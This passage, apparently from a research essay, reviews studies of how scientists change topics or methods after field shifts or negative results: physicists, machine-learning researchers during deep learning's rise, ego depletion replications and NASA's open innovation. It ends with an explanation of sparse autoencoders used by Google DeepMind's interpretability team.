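Calling these learning costs is also an interpretation. Like Myers's price for moving biomedical scientists, they include anything that makes a move unattractive. Two topics that share many experts probably also share conferences, departments and friendships, so a physicist who moved between them would keep more contacts as well as more knowledge.

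The calculation assumes that the cost per unit of attention stays the same however many people make the same move. Gautheron notes that in practice it would rise as less suitable people had to switch. The mathematicians in Borjas and Doran's study may have faced something similar, since their delays grew when many people were leaving the same fields. After a negative result, the first few moves to a neighbouring topic could have a low cost and later ones a much higher one.

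### Who changed topic

Physicists with broader expertise changed more. Gautheron measured breadth with a number that equals 4 for someone who divides their work evenly among four topics, and less if one topic dominates. The average was 5.6 for the physicists' own expertise and 7.8 for that of their collaborators. The main effect sizes appear as numbers in the January 2024 draft:

- An increase of one standard deviation in a physicist's own breadth went with a change score 0.28 standard deviations higher.
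- The same increase in the variety of their collaborators' expertise, beyond what their own breadth would predict, went with a score 0.09 higher.
- The same increase in the size of their network, which gives more weight to close collaborators, went with a score 0.22 lower.

These differences are modest. Judging from the spread of the scores, 0.28 standard deviations is about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. All the factors in the published analysis together explained only 17% of the variation between individuals.

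In the draft, physicists who had kept the same affiliation throughout also changed topics less, by 0.14 standard deviations. Gautheron suggested that institutions might be using temporary contracts to push people into new topics. In the published version, which accounts for how long each physicist had been publishing, the effect is no longer discernible. Physicists with long careers changed topics less and were more likely to have stable posts, which probably explains the earlier result. The affiliation data are noisy, though, so job security could still matter.

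The finding on large networks may partly reflect how physicists share credit. Someone with many collaborators can appear on papers about an old topic while doing little of the work, which makes their interests look more stable than they are. When Gautheron counted only papers on which the physicist was first or last author, the direct effect of network size shrank. This check is imperfect because particle physicists often list authors alphabetically.

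Physicists with more varied collaborators were more likely to enter new topics, but no more likely to leave old ones. Physicists in general tended to move towards topics their collaborators already knew, especially when few people knew both the old topic and the new one. A collaborator who knows the new topic therefore seems most useful when it is far from the old one, because the newcomer has more to learn. Gautheron measured these collaborations in 2000–2009, before the papers used to measure topic changes, so the physicists had not acquired them by moving. But a taste for exploring could still explain both the varied collaborators and the changes of topic.

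Specialists tended to stay with the topics they knew best. Gautheron warns that they risk a sunk cost fallacy, continuing with a topic because of the work they have already put into it even when another has become better. Staying isn't always a mistake, since specialists would have more to relearn if they switched.

### Short moves and good ones

The study measures which topics physicists turned to, but it doesn't compare the citations, jobs or discoveries of physicists who moved with those of physicists who stayed. The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues found suggests that moving to a nearby topic hurts a researcher's impact less than moving to a distant one, but a topic that requires little new learning can still be unproductive.

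Some particle physicists have shifted to dark matter, but a rival approach tries to explain the same astronomical observations by changing the theory of gravity instead of adding unseen matter. Gautheron suggests that particle physicists prefer dark matter largely because it is a natural extension of their earlier work, while modified gravity would make little use of what they know. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that dark matter is the better explanation. A topic may also grow partly because many people can move into it easily. The optimal-transport calculation doesn't account for this, because it takes the growth as given and only works out who should move.

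Physicists with varied contacts may also have an incentive to stay on their current topics until colleagues have tested the alternatives. Waiting saves each of them the effort of exploring, but if most of them wait, the field learns little about topics far from its current expertise.

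## Machine-learning researchers when deep learning took over

Gautheron could see where particle physicists' attention went, but not whether those who switched topics did better than those who stayed. The field of machine learning allows that comparison. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented AlexNet, a program that recognizes what is in a photograph. It was the first to get fewer than 25% of the pictures wrong on ImageNet, a standard test. AlexNet was a deep neural network, which puts its input through many layers of simple calculations and learns the settings of those calculations from data. Most researchers had thought such networks too slow to train and lacking in theoretical elegance, and worked on other statistical methods. Over the next decade, deep learning displaced many of those methods at the field's main conferences.

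Bao and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers through the rise of deep learning. All had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time, where papers count as full publications. Bao and Li tracked their papers at these conferences up to 2022. After 2012, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work wrote more papers, but their papers tended to receive fewer citations each.

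### Measuring persistence

Persistence is how similar a researcher's new work is to their own earlier work. To measure it, Bao and Li used SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific papers, which turns a title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar lists. Bao and Li then scored how similar each researcher's papers from one year were to all their earlier papers at the two conferences, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was a little under 0.4.

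A small set of papers looks less similar to a large set than it should, so Bao and Li made the sets equal in size. For a researcher with two papers from 2014 and twelve earlier ones, they compared the two with a random two of the twelve. They repeated this for 1,000 random draws and averaged the results.

The score compares a researcher's later work with their own earlier work, not with deep learning. Someone who gave up kernel methods, a family of older statistical techniques, scores low whether they took up neural networks or another old technique. A neural network specialist from 2005 could score high while working on the method that became dominant. This seems to have happened to some extent. Researchers whose early work was slightly closer than the median to deep learning later published 1.65 papers a year, against 1.50 for those slightly further away, and they changed their work marginally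 less.

To measure impact, Bao and Li ranked each paper from 0 to 100 by citations among all papers from the same conference and year, and averaged the ranks of each researcher's papers for the year. They then estimated how impact and output varied with persistence, adjusting for the researcher's results in the previous year and for the number, status and familiarity of co-authors.

They also included fixed effects for authors and years. An author fixed effect gives each researcher their own baseline, which removes lasting differences between people, as Hill and colleagues did by comparing papers by the same researcher. The analysis then tests whether each researcher falls below their own baseline in years when they stay closer to their past work. A year fixed effect removes anything that affects everyone at once, such as a conference starting to accept more papers.

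Neither accounts for changes in a researcher's own circumstances. For example, a researcher may hire an excellent student trained in neural networks, who causes both a change of direction and a rise in citations in the same year. The method also requires researchers to have published in at least two different years, so the impact estimates use only about 2,700 of the 5,359 researchers.

### Fewer citations, more papers

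Before 2013, researchers' similarity to their own past work had almost no association with their citation rank. Afterwards, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with a citation rank 1.77 percentile points lower and about 0.28 more papers a year. The association with paper count was slightly stronger than before 2013. At those rates, a researcher whose similarity score dropped from 0.6 to 0.3 could expect a rank about 5 points higher and 0.8 fewer papers a year. Researchers in this group typically published one or two papers a year.

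Researchers who changed direction published less at NeurIPS and ICML, more likely because they spent time learning new methods than because they were sending papers to ICLR, a conference that deep learning researchers founded in 2013. ICLR accounted for only 6.8% of the group's papers in its first five years. When Bao and Li added ICLR papers to the data, persistent researchers still published more, though the drop in impact for those who changed direction shrank slightly, to 1.54 points. Time spent learning was also the likelier reason that mathematicians took longer over papers outside their usual fields.

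Relative to 2012, the impact cost was near zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew unevenly to 2.8 points per 0.1 of similarity in 2022, the only year whose figure is clearly different from zero on its own. Researchers who stayed with an old method for two or three years to see whether deep learning would last seem to have lost little impact at the time. They may have lost some later, since people who moved in 2013 had a head start that doesn't show up in a same-year comparison.

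Very large departures from past work and very high persistence were both uncommon. The table divides the years after 2012 into four bands. A researcher-year is one researcher's papers from one year.

| Similarity to own earlier work | Share of researcher-years | Share of papers | Researcher-years in the top tenth for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 12.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% |
| 0.25–0.5 | 59.7% | 42.2% | 11.4% |
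| 0.5–0.75 | 23.8% | 35.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.75–1 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 0.3% |

The last column exaggerates the advantage of moving because each impact figure is an average over a year's papers. Persistent researchers published more, so their averages were less likely to be extreme. For example, a researcher whose only paper of the year ranks at 95 has an outstanding year, but publishing three more papers ranked at 50 would lower the average to 61.

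In the first version of the study, from July 2025, Bao and Li reported that impact rose most for researchers in the second band, and recommended balancing old and new work. When they tested this for a later version, they found that average impact instead fell steadily as persistence rose. Most of the top results come from the second band because most of the researchers are in it.

Whether persistence helped researchers also depends on how one weighs output against impact. Bao and Li multiplied each researcher's number of papers by their average rank to get an impact-weighted output, which rose with persistence throughout. Researchers with persistence scores of 0.6 to 0.7 had an average rank 4.3 points lower than those scoring 0.3 to 0.4, but published almost one more paper a year. For example, two papers ranked at 60 give a total of 120, while three ranked at 56 give 168. By this measure,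 researchers who stayed close to their old work did better, even while deep learning was taking over.

This way of counting treats two papers at the 45th percentile as equal to one at the 90th, though the higher-ranked paper may well have several times as many citations as the other two combined. The impact figures matter more for anyone who thinks a field advances mainly through its best papers.

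The output figures also vary more with how persistence is measured. When Bao and Li measured it by each researcher's mix of 30 topics instead of by text, a one-standard-deviation increase in persistence was associated with 0.08 more papers a year. With a text measure that looked back only five years, it was associated with 0.25 more. Impact was lower by a similar amount in both cases, at 2.6 and 2.3 percentile points. One possible reason is that the quirks of individual papers cancel out across a large set, so a researcher's work may look more consistent in a year when they publish a lot.

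### Prolific researchers and old teams

Prolific researchers changed direction least. Each additional paper in one year was associated with a similarity score about 0.03 higher in the next. Past citations mattered much less. A citation rank 20 points higher was associated with an increase of only about 0.003. Steady publishing, rather than fame, seems to have kept people on a topic. Bao and Li suggest that employers and funders who reward publication counts may discourage researchers from adapting when their field changes.

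Larger teams and teams whose members had worked together for longer also moved less. Work by long-standing teams had less impact too, ranking about 3.5 points lower for each additional paper that a researcher had already written with their average co-author. After 2013, researchers still publishing at the two conferences increasingly worked with new people. A new colleague may bring the missing knowledge, as collaborators did for the physicists who moved into unfamiliar topics. Researchers may also have decided to change direction first and then looked for people who could help.

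### How well the cost holds up

A researcher who keeps working on kernel methods will lose citations if fewer people work on them, however good the papers are. The declining popularity of topics, rather than persistence, could therefore explain the loss. To test this, Bao and Li sorted papers into 30 topics and ranked each one only against papers on the same topic from the same year. The loss associated with a 0.1 rise in similarity fell from 1.54 points to 1.24 (both figures include ICLR papers), so the popularity of topics explains about a fifth of it.

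That share may be too low, because thirty topics covering twenty years of machine learning are broad. A topic such as image recognition could include both the old methods and the networks that replaced them. Bao and Li also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a preference for deep learning among the people who ran these conferences from a real difference in quality.

Bao and Li also compared different researchers with each other. They divided those who kept publishing at the conferences after 2013 into a more and a less persistent half, then formed 926 pairs with one member from each half. Paired researchers had similar records before 2013, including output, impact, co-authors and closeness to deep learning. The more persistent members published 0.84 more papers a year. Their papers ranked about one point lower, but that difference is not statistically significant, and the data are consistent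 with anything from about three points lower to one point higher.

Bao and Li think, plausibly, that this test was too crude to detect the cost because it gives each researcher a single label for a whole decade. But someone deciding what to work on for the next ten years faces the kind of choice the matched comparison describes, and in that comparison the loss of output is clear but the gain in impact is not. The evidence for an impact cost comes mostly from differences between years within a career.

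The number of original researchers publishing at one of the two conferences also fell, from 1,398 in 2012 to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, before recovering to 841 in 2022. Some of this fall was inevitable, because Bao and Li chose people who had published there by 2012, and many students publish one paper and leave. Those who left had published less, had fewer citations and were younger on average than those who stayed, but they had not been noticeably more persistent.

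Researchers who stop appearing at conferences may still be doing research. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found that large numbers of AI researchers moved to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Some may have influenced the field more after they moved, without publishing at all.

The result depends on what one assumes about the researchers who left. The estimated loss of impact from persistence rose slightly, to 1.93 points, when Bao and Li assumed that the leavers had kept their earlier level of impact, and disappeared when they assumed that the leavers had none. They consider the second assumption unrealistic, partly because people went on citing the leavers' older papers. They don't claim to have identified a causal effect with any of their methods. At most, the evidence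 supports the conclusion that persistence probably reduced impact modestly, and that the reduction grew as deep learning spread.

### Why the pivot penalty points the other way

Hill and colleagues found that a paper's chance of becoming a hit falls from 7.4% to 2.2% as its authors move further from their earlier work, a pattern called the pivot penalty. In machine learning after 2012, however, papers further from their authors' earlier work ranked higher. Deep learning explains only part of this difference, because Bao and Li found almost no link between staying close to earlier work and impact even for papers from before 2013. If the pivot penalty had applied to those papers, the ones closer to their authors' earlier work would have had more impact.

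Hill and colleagues measure how far researchers move by comparing the journals their papers cite, while Bao and Li compare the papers' topics. A researcher who switched from kernel methods to neural networks could keep citing the same conferences, so the journal measure would barely distinguish this person from a colleague who stayed. The two are even harder to tell apart because databases treat each year's proceedings as a new journal, which makes both appear to move. Nearly every move in Bao and Li's data is short compared with moves across science as a whole, because the researchers published both their old and new work at machine learning conferences.

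The studies also look back over different periods. Suppose a researcher took up deep learning in 2013 and published a widely cited paper on it in 2018. Hill and colleagues, who look back three years, would count the paper as a success for staying close to earlier work. Bao and Li would compare it with all the researcher's work since 2003, including ten years of kernel methods, and be more likely to count it as a success for having moved. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from classifying the same papers differently, but this can't be the main explanation, because Bao and Li found a similar cost when they looked back only five years.

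Another difference is that Bao and Li's impact measure covers only papers that a selective conference accepted. If reviewers were harder on newcomers to a topic, only the newcomers' best papers would appear in the data, and those would draw more citations on average. The rejected papers would show up as lower output, which Bao and Li also found. But selective venues alone can't turn a penalty into a gain, since Hill and colleagues still found a penalty when they compared papers by the same person in the same journal.

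Moving to a rising method in one's own field should set a researcher back less than moving to a distant field. Someone who had spent ten years on image recognition with kernel methods still knew the problem, the data and how tests can mislead. They had to learn one new method, but kept their contacts and audience. In Gautheron's terms, this is layering, because the new knowledge adds to the old. A criminologist who takes up epidemiology has to learn the problem as well, and compete with epidemiologists whose knowledge is as valuable as ever.

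Few people have much of a lead in a method's early years. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted a paper to the first ICLR in 2013, and they accounted for about two-thirds of all submissions. Anyone who joined soon afterwards had little literature to catch up on, so the burden of knowledge was light. The number of people who might cite a deep learning paper was also growing quickly. In biomedicine, where no single method displaced the others in this way, de Rassenfosse and colleagues found instead that specialization brought more citations.

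Deep learning was also an extreme case. Bao and Li point out that companies accelerated it, that researchers adopted it unusually fast, and that machine learning conferences publish quickly and older papers there soon lose attention. They expect researchers who keep their topics to lose less in fields that change more slowly. The episode is easier to judge in hindsight. A researcher in 2013 who left kernel methods for some other promising technique may have gained nothing, and nobody could be sure then which technique would succeed.

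### A better rival and a failed method

Older methods such as kernel methods lost value because deep learning worked better on many of the same problems. Kernel methods still worked as well in 2015 as they had in 2010, and papers about them were still correct.

When a rival method succeeds, as deep learning did with AlexNet, researchers who want to leave an old method can see which new one to learn. Conferences, employers and readers were also becoming more interested in deep learning. After a negative result, researchers may know only that they should stop. They have to search for a new topic, and may end up in one where others already have years of experience. Their position is then closer to that of researchers who had relied on papers that were later retracted, who lost impact after the retraction even though, on average, they changed topics only slightly.

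Staying also has different consequences after a negative result. Machine-learning researchers who kept their topics published more than those who moved, because conferences still accepted work on those topics. If a method is shown not to work, the people who stay with it may lose output as well as impact. They may also have less time to decide, because a funder or employer can end a project within months of a disappointing test, whereas the disadvantage of staying took about three years to appear in machine learning.

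Some negative results do point to an alternative, such as a test in which a new tool does worse than a simple one that everybody already had. The team then has a better tool, but may not have a new topic to research. In 2013, deep learning had enough unsolved problems to occupy thousands of newcomers for a decade, while an old, simple tool may have few left.

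## When identity rests on a theory or method: ego depletion and NASA

Some researchers stay with a failed method even when they have an alternative and the skills to pursue it. One possible reason is their identity as researchers, which includes how they see themselves and how colleagues see them. A specialist in a method has more to give up than someone who regards it as one tool among several. Two cases show how people react when results threaten such an identity. In psychology, large experiments failed to find an effect that hundreds of studies had reported. At NASA, outsiders solved problems that the agency's scientists considered theirs to solve.

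### How a method becomes part of a researcher

A doctoral student may spend five years learning a method from a supervisor who built a career on it. The student's first job title may include the method, and colleagues may start to introduce them as "the interpretability person". They see the same people at the same workshops every year. Étienne Wenger, who studied groups that form around a shared practice, described identity partly as membership of such a community. *Collaborations for Leadership in Applied Health Research and Care* summarizes his view as saying that membership itself comes to count as a kind of competence. Public predictions add to the attachment, because a researcher who has told a conference that a method will work has to admit a mistake to leave it.

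Identity is easy to confuse with other reasons for staying. Skill, meaning what a researcher can do, and reputation, meaning what other people will reward them for, can each make leaving hard even for someone with no attachment to the method. Another reason is escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment in which business students played an executive handing out research money. When a division was doing badly, students who had chosen to fund it gave it more money than students who had inherited the choice.

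A thought experiment can help show why a researcher stays with a theory or method. If the researcher could retrain for free and move to an equally prestigious post, someone who was staying only because of skills or reputation would accept. Someone who still refused might be protecting an identity or justifying an old decision. A colleague with the same training who joined the project last month has no old decision to justify, so if that colleague would refuse too, identity is the likelier explanation. But both may refuse because they believe the method works, and they may be right.

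### The effect that shrank

Ego depletion is the theory that self-control runs down with use, so that resisting one temptation leaves less of it for the next task. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and his students began testing the idea in the 1990s. In their best-known experiment, students who had to eat radishes and leave a plate of chocolates alone gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. A 2010 meta-analysis pooled 198 comparisons between depleted and non-depleted groups and found an average effect of *d* = 0.62, meaning that the groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had not used up their self-control would do better than a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time.

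The meta-analysis included no unpublished studies. In *The Future of Ego Depletion Research*, a public discussion in 2016, Baumeister and Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who had spent years on the topic, disagreed about how much this mattered. Inzlicht pointed out that small studies had found much larger effects than big ones, and that the largest study, with about 500 participants, had found an effect of only 0.18. One would expect this pattern if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Baumeister replied that if the effect were pure chance, as many studies would show self-control improving after use as show it declining. That would follow only if researchers and journals were equally keen to publish results in both directions, which Inzlicht doubted.

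To get an unbiased figure, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same experiment on 2,141 people, with the procedure and analysis fixed in advance (*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 2016). For about seven and a half minutes, participants pressed a button whenever a word contained an "e", unless another vowel was next to it or one letter away. They then did a second task that measured self-control by reaction times. The effect was 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.15. According to Discover, only one of the laboratories had predicted no effect.

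Three more projects of this kind followed. Dang and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, found a small, statistically significant effect. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found a small effect that was not statistically significant. Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, made the first task much longer (30 to 40 minutes) and found a moderate effect that barely varied between laboratories.

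| Study | Laboratories | Participants | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

### Baumeister, Vohs and Inzlicht

Baumeister and his long-time collaborator Kathleen Vohs answered the first replication within months. In *Misguided Effort With Elusive Implications* (2016), they argued that it had not tested their theory. In the usual version of the task, people first get into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then have to restrain themselves. The replication skipped the first stage, so participants had no habit to override. Participants also reported being frustrated but not tired. Baumeister had suggested several older procedures, but the organizers wanted something that would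 run on a computer in any language. He and Vohs then sent the organizers a newer procedure that met these requirements, and later called the decision to use it foolish.

Inzlicht's laboratory had taken part, and he had expected a positive result. In *Updating Beliefs*, a blog post from April 2016, he wrote that he was "gutted" by the outcome. He agreed that the older version of the task would have been better. But he knew of two published studies that had reported depletion after only twenty trials of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Twenty trials take about a minute and much less effort than the replication's task. If that is enough to deplete people, seven and a half minutes of hunting for vowels should have been too. Otherwise, the two studies probably reported an effect that wasn't there.

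This argument is hard to answer because defending the theory against one failed replication casts doubt on many of its successes. Even so, Inzlicht said in 2016 that he still believed in depletion and would want a few more large replications to fail before he abandoned the laboratory effect. He did change his advice on method immediately. He stopped recommending reaction-time tests and suggested that the tiring task should last 30 to 45 minutes or more.

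Baumeister said in the discussion with Inzlicht that the replication had "no impact" on his thinking, and that he wouldn't know what to believe in social psychology if the effect did not exist. His view of the whole field seemed to rest on one theory. Yet he and Vohs had accepted in print that the burden of proof was now theirs, and promised a larger test with better procedures. Vohs then led such a test, and she and her colleagues published the result, which was that the planned analysis found no significant effect. When they included all the participants they had planned to exclude, the effect was significant but only 0.08, about an eighth of the 2010 estimate.

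In a later essay, *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister calls the theory one of the best-replicated findings in social psychology. He counts two of the four large projects as complete successes and two as partial ones. He argues that most experiments that found no effect had failed to tire people out, and cites a reanalysis of the 2016 data in which participants who felt more tired after the demanding task did worse on the next one. But fatigue was not randomly assigned. People who are bad at such tasks, or bored by them, might both report more fatigue and do worse on the next task.

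Inzlicht, like Baumeister, had a lot to lose by giving up ego depletion. In *The Collapse of Ego Depletion*, he recalls accepting one of social psychology's highest honours in early 2015 for a theory of willpower that he had spent years refining. But he was best known for explaining depletion by a change in motivation rather than a shortage of fuel, so he could give up the fuel explanation and keep studying effort and tiredness. Baumeister had seen the effect appear in his own laboratory for two decades, which gave him reason to trust it as well as to be fond of it. By his own account his career is nearly over, so retraining and job prospects can hardly explain his position. Reputation, identity, escalation of commitment and honest belief remain possible explanations, and we can't tell from his public writing which of them apply.

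Both men accept the 2025 result, but they still disagree about what it means. Baumeister thinks it confirms the theory. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue* (February 2026), Inzlicht finds it about as convincing as results in psychology get. But he says that half an hour of hard mental work produces ordinary fatigue, which other researchers have studied for more than a century. He argues that the result doesn't support the 1,000 or so older studies, most of which used short tasks. He estimates that repeating each one properly will take about 320 participants. For an effect as large as the 2010 estimate, about 80 would have been enough.

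So part of the remaining dispute is over whether to call the effect depletion or fatigue. Inzlicht thinks some of the theory's originators wanted depletion to be something other than fatigue, and so ignored the older research. If he is right, attachment to an agenda did harm long before the first failed replication, because it cut researchers off from people who could have told them that their tasks were too short.

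### Beliefs change more easily than habits

Founders of a theory are unusual, so the reactions of psychologists in general may be better evidence of how common such attachment is. McDiarmid, in *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), asked 1,096 psychologists to estimate the size of various effects before and after seeing the results of large replications. They changed their estimates about as much as they had said they would, but less than someone who trusted the results should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for adjusting a belief to new evidence. Psychologists who were personally invested in an effect did not seem to change their minds less than others.

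That finding counts against the idea that identity generally blinds researchers to evidence. It is less informative about people like Baumeister, since few participants can have founded the theories in question. Participants also give up nothing by changing an estimate in a survey, whereas acting on the new estimate might mean abandoning a laboratory's main project.

Citations changed very little after failed replications. Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, followed four prominent findings that large replications had contradicted, and found only a small drop in favourable citations. von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, compared 98 studies from the psychology reproducibility project. Those that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that succeeded, a difference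 that could be due to chance. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) examined a larger sample of 228 studies that failed to replicate, and found an average citation loss of 14% over 14 years. Retracted biomedical papers, by comparison, lost 69% of their citations.

Most of this persistence probably has little to do with identity, because many authors may never have heard of the replication. In von Hippel's sample, fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication. Attachment is a more plausible explanation for authors who did know of the replication. Hardwicke and colleagues found that only about half of the articles that mentioned the replication and still cited the original favourably gave a reason for siding with the original.

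Inzlicht and Friese report in *The Past, Present, and Future of Ego Depletion* (2019) that many social psychologists had stopped studying ego depletion because it had become too controversial. They give no count, and nobody seems to have tracked what those researchers did next.

### NASA's problem solvers

The psychologists had to decide whether to believe a disappointing result, whereas scientists at NASA faced other people's success in solving NASA's research problems. In 2009 the Houston-based directorate responsible for astronauts' health posted 14 of its most important research problems on three websites where anybody could propose a solution, with prizes of $15,000 to $30,000. This approach, known as open innovation, drew more than 3,000 people from 80 countries. NASA's own staff judged that three of the problems had been fully solved and six partly.

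The biggest surprise was a new way to predict solar storms, which can endanger astronauts and disable satellites. The best existing methods gave one or two hours' warning and were right half the time. A semi-retired radio engineer in rural New Hampshire submitted a method that used ground-based radio equipment instead of satellite data. It gave eight hours' warning, and in NASA's tests it was right at least 80% of the time. Staff working on the 14 problems in the usual way made no major advance in the same period, but their projects normally took three to five years, so a comparison over a few months puts them at a disadvantage.

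*Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2018) followed 98 of the directorate's scientists and engineers from 2009 to 2012, using regular visits, 104 interviews and project documents. Open innovation required them to describe problems they could not solve, hand them to strangers, and then judge and use the solutions that came back. When managers proposed making this routine, some of the staff were deeply offended. One called it a "slap in the face", and another said that asking outsiders for the answer was like cheating. They had joined NASA to solve hard problems, often for less money than they could earn elsewhere. Posters and T-shirts at the space centre carried the words "I am an innovator".

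In meetings with managers, the objectors mostly raised legal and purchasing difficulties. Managers fixed these quickly, but the resistance continued. This is some of the better evidence in the study, because people whose real concern was these difficulties should have stopped resisting once they were fixed.

Over the next two years, 43% of the 98 opened up their work, 13% completely and 30% in part. Another 33% protected it, and the rest had little to do with the experiment. Only 11% of the 98 resisted openly. The other 22% who protected their work praised open innovation and took part, but they posted minor problems and ignored the answers. One lead scientist could not remember where he had put a solution from outsiders. A manager who counted everyone taking part would have put adoption at 65%, but about a third of those people had changed nothing.

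The people who changed had begun to describe their work differently. In one meeting, a respected scientist lost patience and told her colleagues that their job was to seek solutions, whether from the laboratory or from outside. Many began calling themselves "solution seekers". They stopped defining themselves by the methods of their work and returned to its purpose. They learned to describe problems so that outsiders could understand them, and tested outside ideas as strictly as their own. When astronauts on the space station urgently needed a medical device in 2012, an engineer spent a weekend searching online and found a doctor who had built one in his garage. Colleagues retold the story as they had once told stories about inventors.

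People who had moved between projects, units or disciplines earlier in their careers were more likely to change. Age, education, seniority, patents, publications and success in finding solutions through the websites did not predict who would change. Earlier moves may loosen people's attachment to any one way of working, but this may also be a selection effect, since flexible people may be the ones who move. The same doubt applies to the particle physicists with broader expertise, who also changed topic more.

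The NASA case comes closer than the psychology case to the conditions of the thought experiment, free retraining and an equal post. The new approach required some learning, but much less than a new science would. Nobody had a failing project to justify, so escalation of commitment is an unlikely explanation. Prestige is harder to rule out, because NASA's awards and credit still favoured people who solved problems themselves, so a solution seeker risked less recognition. But everybody faced that risk, and colleagues in the same laboratory with similar training reacted in opposite ways.

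The evidence that identity caused the difference is weaker than Lifshitz-Assaf suggests. The evidence about how people saw themselves and what they did came from the same interviews and meetings, and one researcher interpreted all of it. People who try open innovation and like it may start calling themselves solution seekers afterwards. Lifshitz-Assaf found that changes in identity and in work reinforced each other, so it is hard to say which came first. The study also covers only one organization, whose people changed how they worked without leaving their fields.

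Neither case lets us estimate how long identity delays a move. That would require comparing researchers who had similar skills and prospects but differed in attachment, as measured before the bad news arrived. The NASA study does suggest that researchers who identify with a question find it easier to drop a method than those who identify with the method, and that public agreement is a poor sign of which kind a researcher is.

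### The case for holding on

Stubbornness can help a field even when it harms the stubborn person. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued around 1970 that new evidence almost never refutes a research programme at once, because its supporters can adjust secondary assumptions while keeping the central idea. One of his examples was William Prout's 1815 proposal that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute it, but a century later researchers found that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Lakatos thought it could be rational to stay with a struggling programme, as long as its supporters were candid about its record.

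Philip Kitcher gave a different argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), which is about how a community should divide its researchers among competing methods. As an invented example, suppose ten researchers can work on two methods, and five people can give either a fair trial. Method A has a 60% chance of working and method B has a 30% chance, independently. If everyone chooses A, the field succeeds 60% of the time. If they split evenly, at least one method works 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 72% of the time. Five people who refuse to give up B, for whatever reason, therefore raise the field's chance of success by 12 percentage points.

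The benefit depends on how much chance B still has. If a negative result cuts it from 30% to 5%, the same five people add only 2 points, and they could probably do more good elsewhere. Kitcher also noted that wanting credit can spread researchers across methods even if they aren't attached to any of them, because a researcher in a smaller group shares the credit with fewer others.

Ego depletion provides evidence for both sides. If everyone had left in 2016, nobody would have run the experiment that found a solid effect in 2025. The researchers who ran it kept the question but changed the method, and they committed in advance to a test that could have failed. It is less clear that the field needed them to keep the theory, because fatigue researchers already knew that long effort impairs performance.

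Useful persistence also has to meet Lakatos's condition about candour. Vohs met it by publishing a result that went against her own theory. Baumeister's tally of two successes and two partial successes is harder to reconcile with it, since two of the four projects found no significant effect in their planned analyses. The NASA staff who only pretended to adopt open innovation secretly kept using their old methods, so their managers could not know that NASA was still pursuing both approaches.

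## Google DeepMind's interpretability team after sparse autoencoders disappointed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent most of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools meant to show which concepts a neural network is using. In March 2025 the team reported that SAEs had performed worse than a much simpler tool in a practical test, and that it would put less effort into improving them. In December it announced a new research agenda. The team published its reasons and argued about them in public, unlike the NASA staff who quietly ignored outsiders' solutions, so readers can see which work it gave up and which it kept.

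### How an SAE works

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which can be thousands of entries long. Ideally, a researcher could read the list directly, for example by finding a number that rises whenever the text is about cars. Anthropic (2023) explained that this often fails because a single neuron (a unit that produces one number) can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

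The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network representing more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents cats as (1, 0), cars as (−0.5, 0.87) and Paris as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value changes with all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret alone. But someone who knew the direction for each concept could read (2, 0) as "cats, with strength 2".

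An SAE tries to learn such directions from data. In its basic form, it turns a list of activations *x* into a list of features *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from them:

*f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of *D* is the direction for one feature. Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *D* and *c* to make this sum small:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*f*(*i*)|

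The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the SAE for using many features at once. The list *f* is usually much longer than *x*, but nearly all of its entries are zero for any one token. Researchers then try to name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

If every concept had its own feature, researchers could look through the features and notice dangerous concepts that nobody had thought to look for. In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic science on them. That July, the team released *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of SAEs for the company's open Gemma models.

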